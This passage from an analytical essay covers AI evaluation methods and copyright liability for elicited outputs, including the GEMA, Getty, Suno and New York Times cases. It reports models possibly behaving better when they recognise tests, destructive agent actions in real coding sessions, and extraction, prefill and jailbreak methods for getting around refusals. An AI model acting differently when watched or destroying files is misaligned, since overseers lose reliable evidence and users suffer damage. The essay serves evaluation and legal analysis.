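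The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. The forecasts can help evaluators decide where to test further, but a single forecast is weak evidence that a model is safe to release. They also depend heavily on ten queries, so a different sample from the same source could give a noticeably different curve.

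The choice of inputs limits what the result shows about unprompted behaviour. The researchers asked for queries that would bring out harmful answers, so the forecasts cover attempted misuse by people who do not adapt their approach. In one version, they also measured the probability of a key word after supplying the answer up to that word. This gives higher probabilities and needs little computation, but it applies only if an attacker can prefill the reply. To forecast behaviour in ordinary use, a developer would need to start with a random sample of ordinary queries.

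### Misconduct that no tester asked for

The same problems arise with agents, where the behaviour is an action such as deleting files or hiding a message. In the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, where no instruction asked for misconduct, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none in 1,448 samples from one environment. By the formula above, that result is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.2% in that environment. Estimating a rate for real work from it would require knowing how often real tasks resemble the environment.

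Real work provides better inputs. The destructive coding sessions in Anthropic's April 2026 system card came from actual use, but a collection of failures doesn't show how often they happen. To get a rate, a developer has to sample sessions at random, have reviewers check them for destructive actions, and divide the number of cases by the number of sessions reviewed. Searching only for complaints or error messages would miss damage that nobody noticed.

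Outside evaluators usually have to rely on tests, and a model may behave better when it recognises one, as Claude Mythos Preview may have done in the sabotage tests. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test inputs and would misbehave only when it doesn't recognise the test. Of 10,000 clean trials, only 2,000 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its misbehaviour rate rises from 0.03% to 0.15%. If the model recognises every test, the trials set no upper bound.

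A model may recognise a test without saying so in its output, so an evaluator can't rely on counting the runs in which it mentions one. A better check is to take inputs from real sessions, with the users' permission, and compare how often the target behaviour occurs on those and on the test inputs. If the rates differ, the evaluator should report the rate on real inputs as the propensity and the rate on test inputs as a result for that test.

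## Who answers for the output in law

Copyright disputes over elicited outputs raise two legal questions. One is whether the model itself contains a copy of the work, in which case storing or distributing the model may infringe copyright even if nobody sees an output. The other is whether a particular output infringes and, if so, who made it.

When a legal claim is about the model, the output is only evidence, so a contrived prompt might not weaken the claim, provided the prompt doesn't contain the text it brings out. Cooper and colleagues used an elaborate procedure to get a whole novel out of Llama 3.1 70B, but the text still had to come from the model. A contrived prompt may be decisive if the claim is about the output, because a court may conclude that the person who wrote the prompt made the copy.

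### Direct liability, secondary liability and volitional conduct

A person is directly liable for an infringement if they commit it themselves, for example by copying a book. Secondary liability is responsibility for somebody else's infringement. In the United States, a company can be secondarily liable if it encourages infringement, or if it profits from infringement while having the right and ability to stop it, but only if somebody has infringed directly. British lawyers use the similar term "secondary infringement" differently. Adde (2026) describes the secondary infringement claim in *Getty Images v Stability AI* as being about importing and distributing an infringing copy.

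US courts also require volitional conduct for direct liability. The defendant must have done something to cause the particular copy, beyond running a system that other people use. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2004 ruling that direct liability requires more than "mere ownership of a machine used by others to make illegal copies". The owner of a copy shop is therefore not usually the direct infringer when a customer copies a novel on a self-service machine.

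It is hard to say whether a chatbot's operator is in the same position. A photocopier's customer has to bring the novel, but a chatbot that receives only a title has to supply the text. If a user pastes in a chapter and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot is working as a photocopier. Most memorisation tests fall between these two cases. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) point out in *The Files Are in the Computer* that a video recorder copies any programme equally well, whereas training makes a model better at producing some outputs than others.

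### Whether a memorised work is a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data from the model. They argue that such a model is itself a "copy" under US copyright law. On this view, the copying happens during training, and a recited passage is only a symptom of it. They express no opinion on who should win the pending lawsuits, since a copy can be lawful.

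If a model can continue an old article for hundreds of words but can't do the same for a new one, the prompt isn't doing all the copying. The economist Tyler Cowen implied that it was when he mocked the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI. He suggested that the newspaper should sue toothpick makers too, because if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and translate the number into English, you can find any article you like. But the measurement would need enough digits to spell out the article, so whoever chose the digits would be supplying the text. Unlike the model, the toothpick would also work equally well for an article that nobody had written yet.

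Haviv and colleagues argue that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for copyright infringement. It is not sufficient because the memorised text may be unprotected, or an exception such as fair use may cover the copying. It is not necessary because a novel has "thick" protection, which can extend to its characters and plot, so a thoroughly reworded version may still infringe. A news article that mainly conveys facts has "thin" protection, which covers only near-identical copying. They recommend that evaluators assess outputs by these standards instead of using memorisation as a proxy.

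Little of this contradicts Cooper and Grimmelmann, who don't equate memorisation with infringement either. The main disagreement is over whether extraction proves that the model contains a copy. Haviv and colleagues point out that ordinary software can open a PDF and reproduce it exactly, whereas extraction is unreliable and depends on what the attacker already knows. An encrypted PDF contains as much information as the original, but they think it is arguably not a copy if nobody has the key. They also mention studies that reconstruct pictures from brain scans of people who have seen them. These studies show that the scans contain information about the pictures, but not that anybody's brain contains a copy.

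The objection is strong against a test in which the evaluator supplies half the text and runs no controls. It is much weaker when the prompt is a song title, because a title is public and supplies little of the text. In the brain studies, a separate system trained on natural images fills in what the scan leaves out, but in an extraction test the model being tested usually supplies the missing words itself. Testing a prefix from a comparable book that the model has never seen also helps to control for the attacker's prior knowledge, since that prefix gives similar help.

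### GEMA's questions about nine songs

GEMA, a German collecting society for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of a named song, or for the chorus and then the verses. They used GPT-4 and custom chatbots built on GPT-4o, and no web search took place, so the words could not have come from a retrieved page. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data. The chatbot produced large parts of five songs and recognisable passages from the other four, often with invented lines. For "36 Grad", it gave the chorus word for word and then made up a first verse.

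On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on its main copyright claims against OpenAI, holding that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). OpenAI had argued that its models' parameters reflect patterns learned from all the training data and contain no identifiable record of any one song. The court considered it enough that the models could reproduce the lyrics. It compared the models to MP3 files, which are copies even though compression discards part of the recording, and to a type of image file that scatters its information. It added that a work can be fixed in a model even if extracting it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. On that reasoning, a claim about the model would not fail because the prompt was contrived.

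OpenAI tried to show that a user can make a chatbot produce any text. Its lawyers gave the chatbot 13 small puzzles, such as another word for "without breath", the result of six times six, and the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. They asked for the answers in one sentence, and the chatbot produced a jumble of lines from two of the songs. The court thought the example helped GEMA, because such complicated prompting had little in common with a simple question.

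The puzzles determined every word of the answer, so the same method would produce a sentence even from a song released yesterday. GEMA's questions, by contrast, contained only a title, and a model can't produce the lyrics of a song it has never seen from the title alone. GEMA could have shown this directly by asking the same questions about recent songs.

The evidence for some songs is weaker than the court suggested. The word-for-word matches were 15 words long for "Männer" and 25 for "36 Grad", both shorter than the roughly 37 words that researchers usually require in extraction studies. Coincidence is still unlikely when the question names only the song. But these two outputs are evidence only about the matching passages, whereas the court said that the lyrics had passed completely into the models' parameters.

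### Whether the London court disagreed

One week earlier, the High Court in London had decided the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned its copyright claims about training and outputs. That left the claim that Stability had imported or dealt in an infringing copy, namely the model.

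The judge rejected Getty's copyright claim over Stable Diffusion. According to the law firm CMS, she accepted that a model could in principle be an "article" under the relevant law, but found that Stable Diffusion did not embody any infringing copies of Getty's works. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* reports that this was because the model did not store or reproduce the works.

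The two rulings may give opposite answers to the same legal question, but the evidence also differed. GEMA presented recognisable parts of each lyric. The outputs that helped Getty showed its watermarks, which appear on many photographs, so a model can learn to draw one without memorising any single photograph.

Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement. She also had the court's order record that Getty had withdrawn its main copyright case at the very end and that she had not ruled on it. The decision is therefore no guide to who is responsible under copyright law for an image that a user requests. In May 2026, Hogan Lovells listed the appeal as pending.

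### Simple prompts and provoked outputs

In the GEMA case, OpenAI also argued that the user alone makes the copy, because the prompt largely determines the output. It accused GEMA of provoking the outputs by trying its prompts repeatedly and by describing the custom chatbots as experts in song lyrics. The chatbot's instructions did say that it knew all lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full.

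German courts decide who made a copy partly by asking who controlled the act. LG München I held that OpenAI did. OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, and GEMA's prompts specified none of the content. The court found that entering a prompt does not make the user the copier. German case law treats the user of an online service that records radio programmes as the maker of the recording, but the court found that a model is not a recording device.

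The court accepted that an operator could avoid responsibility if control passed to a user who provoked the output, but it did not define how much provocation that would take. The expert instructions were a form of elicitation because they encouraged the chatbot to answer in full, but they contained no lyrics. The case would have been harder if the prompt had included a song's first verse, and harder still if it had included everything but the last line.

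The court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringements, disclose its revenue from them and pay damages, with fines of up to €250,000 for each future violation. It dismissed the claims that misquoted lyrics had violated the songwriters' personality rights. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, where Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending. The appeal was still undecided on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de.

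### Supplying the lyrics to get the tune

On that day the same court decided a case in which the claimant had supplied much more. GEMA had sued Suno, a US company whose software generates songs, over the music of six pop songs. For each one, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the complete original lyrics, the title and a general style such as "Disco, late 70s", but no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. According to LG München I (2026), they entered the prompt for "Mambo No. 5" 4 times and the prompt for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" 176 times, and made 338 entries in all. For each song, GEMA then submitted the output that showed the infringement most strikingly.

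Suno replied that the prompt is a necessary condition of every output, and that the lyrics had largely determined the tune. The number of syllables and the pattern of stresses constrain the rhythm, and Suno argued that they also constrain the shape of the melody. GEMA accepted only that the lyrics determine which syllables to stress.

The court again held the company responsible. It described the prompts as simple and open-ended because they contained no musical instructions beyond a general style. In its view, repeating them made no difference because GEMA had not adjusted them to steer the result. The number of attempts showed only that the same prompt doesn't always lead to exactly the same infringement.

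Suno is right that GEMA's input was necessary, but that doesn't help Suno's case, since training on the songs may have been just as necessary. Suno's argument about rhythm is better. GEMA claimed only the music, so the lyrics it typed in were not part of the target, but they may still have made the target easier to reach. An evaluator could measure this with a matched comparison. They would enter the lyrics of songs released after Suno's training, make as many attempts as GEMA did, and have listeners judge how close the best result comes to the real tune.

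The court was right that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, but choosing the best result is also a form of help. Suno makes two recordings for each prompt, so GEMA had 352 to choose from for "Atemlos". If a chance resemblance turned up in one recording in 300, and the recordings were independent, GEMA would have had a 69% chance of getting at least one. For "Mambo No. 5", with eight recordings, the chance would have been about 3%, so selection is a weaker explanation there. Selection has little bearing on whether a submitted recording infringes copyright, since one infringing copy is enough, but it matters a great deal for estimating how often an ordinary customer would get one.

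This ruling was not final when laut.de reported it.

### The New York Times and the charge of manipulation

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In the complaint's examples, as Cooper and Grimmelmann describe them, the newspaper supplied the beginning of one of its articles, from a sentence to several paragraphs, and the model returned the next several hundred words with a few scattered changes. In an example from an article about New York's taxi trade, GPT-4 wrote "medallions" where the article has "cabs" and left out some sentences about the city's mayors.

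OpenAI replied in January 2024 that the newspaper had either instructed the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. It called this misuse and "not typical or allowed user activity".

Pointing to the supplied prefixes and repeated attempts is a weak reply to the claim that the model had memorised the articles. Picking the best of a thousand attempts can't plausibly explain a match of several hundred words, and the prefixes did not contain the matching text. It is a better reply to the claim that OpenAI made the copies, because somebody who pastes in several paragraphs of an article to get the rest has done more to bring about the copy than somebody who asks a question about a topic such as taxis.

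However, a prefix is less artificial for news than for novels. News sites often show the opening paragraphs for free, so a reader who wants to get round a paywall may already have the prefix. The ChatGPT logs described earlier are relevant to whether many people do this.

On 4 September 2026, both sides asked for judgment without a trial, so the question of who made the copies was still open.

### When the claimant asks for the copy

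A copyright owner who sues over an output has often requested it themselves. The defendant can then argue that the output does not infringe because the owner authorised it. In the United States, if the owner has no other example of infringement, this argument could also defeat a claim that the company is secondarily liable, because secondary liability requires someone else to have infringed directly.

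Suno made this argument and cited the music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics, in which the publishers' own investigators had obtained the outputs. The Munich judges replied that the California court had not decided the question in its March 2025 order. They also considered it irrelevant to their own case, because GEMA's claim under US law was about the copies Suno had made for training, and the outputs were only evidence of that copying.

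A test output may be worthless as an example of infringement but still be good evidence that the model can produce the text and that other users could get it the same way. This distinction is sound, and evaluators can use it. To show that other users did get the text, the claimant needs logs or another record of real use. A claimant who wants to draw conclusions about ordinary users from a test should at least choose prompts that those users would write.

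Haviv and colleagues report that Getty, in its court case, got the model to produce its watermark by copying the grammar and structure of its own picture captions, and that the court recognised the dependence on such prior information as a limitation. The captions contained no part of an image, so the model still had to produce the watermark itself. But few people write prompts like agency captions, so a rate measured with captions can't be applied to people who type "a cat on a sofa".

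Getty nevertheless won a narrow trade mark claim, which CMS describes as covering isolated, historic reproductions of the iStock and Getty Images watermarks. Law360 reports that Getty welcomed the ruling that Stability could not hold the user accountable for these reproductions. The judge refused Stability permission to appeal on this point.

### Outputs as evidence on fair use

In the United States, outputs can also affect whether the training was lawful. Developers defend training as fair use, an exception that depends partly on whether the use is transformative and whether it harms the market for the original. Suno had trained its model in the United States, so LG München I applied US law to that training and reviewed two US rulings from 2025 on fair use.

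In *Bartz*, the authors' case against Anthropic, nobody presented infringing outputs, and the judge remarked that the authors would have had a different case if users had seen some. In *Kadrey*, the authors' case against Meta, even adversarial prompts recovered only about 50 words and punctuation marks, and the judge concluded that the model did not threaten the books' market by substituting for reading them. The Munich court distinguished both cases. Suno's software had produced music substantially similar to the originals, so the court did not consider the training transformative and rejected the fair use defence.

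Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, but most of the first *Harry Potter* novel. The *Sandman Slim* result fits the evidence in *Kadrey*, but the publisher of *Harry Potter* could have brought very different evidence against the same family of models. A finding about a few books is therefore a poor basis for judging everything a developer trained on.

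The German judges also considered how US law would treat the outputs, and regarded Suno's "material contribution" as direct infringement because the prompts were so open-ended. US lawyers have traditionally discussed material contribution under secondary liability, so an American court might classify the same facts differently. It is also not bound by a German court's reading of US law.

### Testing the claim that the user did it

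A company that blames the user is usually asking the court to treat the prompt as an intervening act that the company could not reasonably be expected to prevent. The strength of this argument depends partly on whether the company could foresee such prompts. People have long looked up song lyrics, and OpenAI advertised ChatGPT with the words "Get answers". The Munich court also found that OpenAI had known about memorisation in its models since at least 2021.

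Suno's position is less clear. It said that pasting in existing lyrics was contrary to the intended use of its software, while GEMA pointed to forum and social media posts in which people did so. The software has a field for lyrics, so Suno must have expected people to paste in words from somewhere.

Elaborate extraction attacks are foreseeable too, since researchers publish them, but few readers would repeat them. A court could reasonably give them little weight when deciding what ordinary users receive, but full weight when deciding what the model contains. Foreseeing misuse is also not necessarily enough for secondary liability in the United States. For example, the maker of a video recorder can foresee that some customers will copy films unlawfully, but is not necessarily liable for that reason alone.

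Safeguards affect responsibility for outputs much more than whether the model holds a copy, because a song may still be in the model even if a filter stops the model from reciting it. Suno told the court that it had filters for copyrighted lyrics, a procedure for removing infringing songs and terms of use that forbid infringement. GEMA replied that these protections were not in place when it sued. A working filter is a stronger defence than terms of use, because a user who gets past it has acted deliberately, while one who breaks the terms may never have read them. An evaluator should therefore record which safeguards were active and what it took to get past them.

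OpenAI argued that it could not entirely prevent its models from reproducing training text, and that no known method could make a model unlearn a particular work. That may excuse an occasional failure, but it doesn't make the user the author of the text. Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that, before release, developers also choose the training data and method, both of which affect how much a model memorises. Developers can also check outputs against a database of copyrighted works.

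Profit is a weaker guide to who is liable. The Munich court counted OpenAI's commercial purpose against it but noted that liability did not require one. Suno sells subscriptions at $10 a month for 500 songs and $30 for 2,000, and lets subscribers use their songs commercially, so both Suno and its subscribers can make money from an infringing recording. Income matters more when it comes from the infringement itself. A company that charges the same fee whatever people ask for gains little from any one copied song, though it may gain much from a reputation for being able to reproduce any song.

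The defence is strongest when the user supplies much of the work or persists against safeguards, and weakest when the user types only a title. Many tests fall between these cases, and the Munich court's distinction between "simple" and "provoked" is too coarse to sort them. The measures described earlier would give a court more evidence, particularly the share of the text supplied in the prompt, the number of attempts and the result for comparable texts that were not in the model's training data.

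### Harmful answers

These rulings concern copyright and trade marks, and none decides who is responsible when a chatbot gives dangerous instructions after a jailbreak. The Munich court's reasoning would be difficult to apply to such a case. A prefill such as "Sure, here are the steps" specifies none of the harmful content, which counts against the developer, but it is also a deliberate way to get around a refusal, which a court could easily call provocation.

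The legal wrong also differs, because an unauthorised copy can be an infringement in itself, while somebody who sues over an injury generally has to show that the answer contributed to it. If the attacker could have found the same steps with an hour of searching, the developer can argue that the injury would have happened anyway. The comparison with a web search could then be central to the case, although it does little to establish who copied a song.
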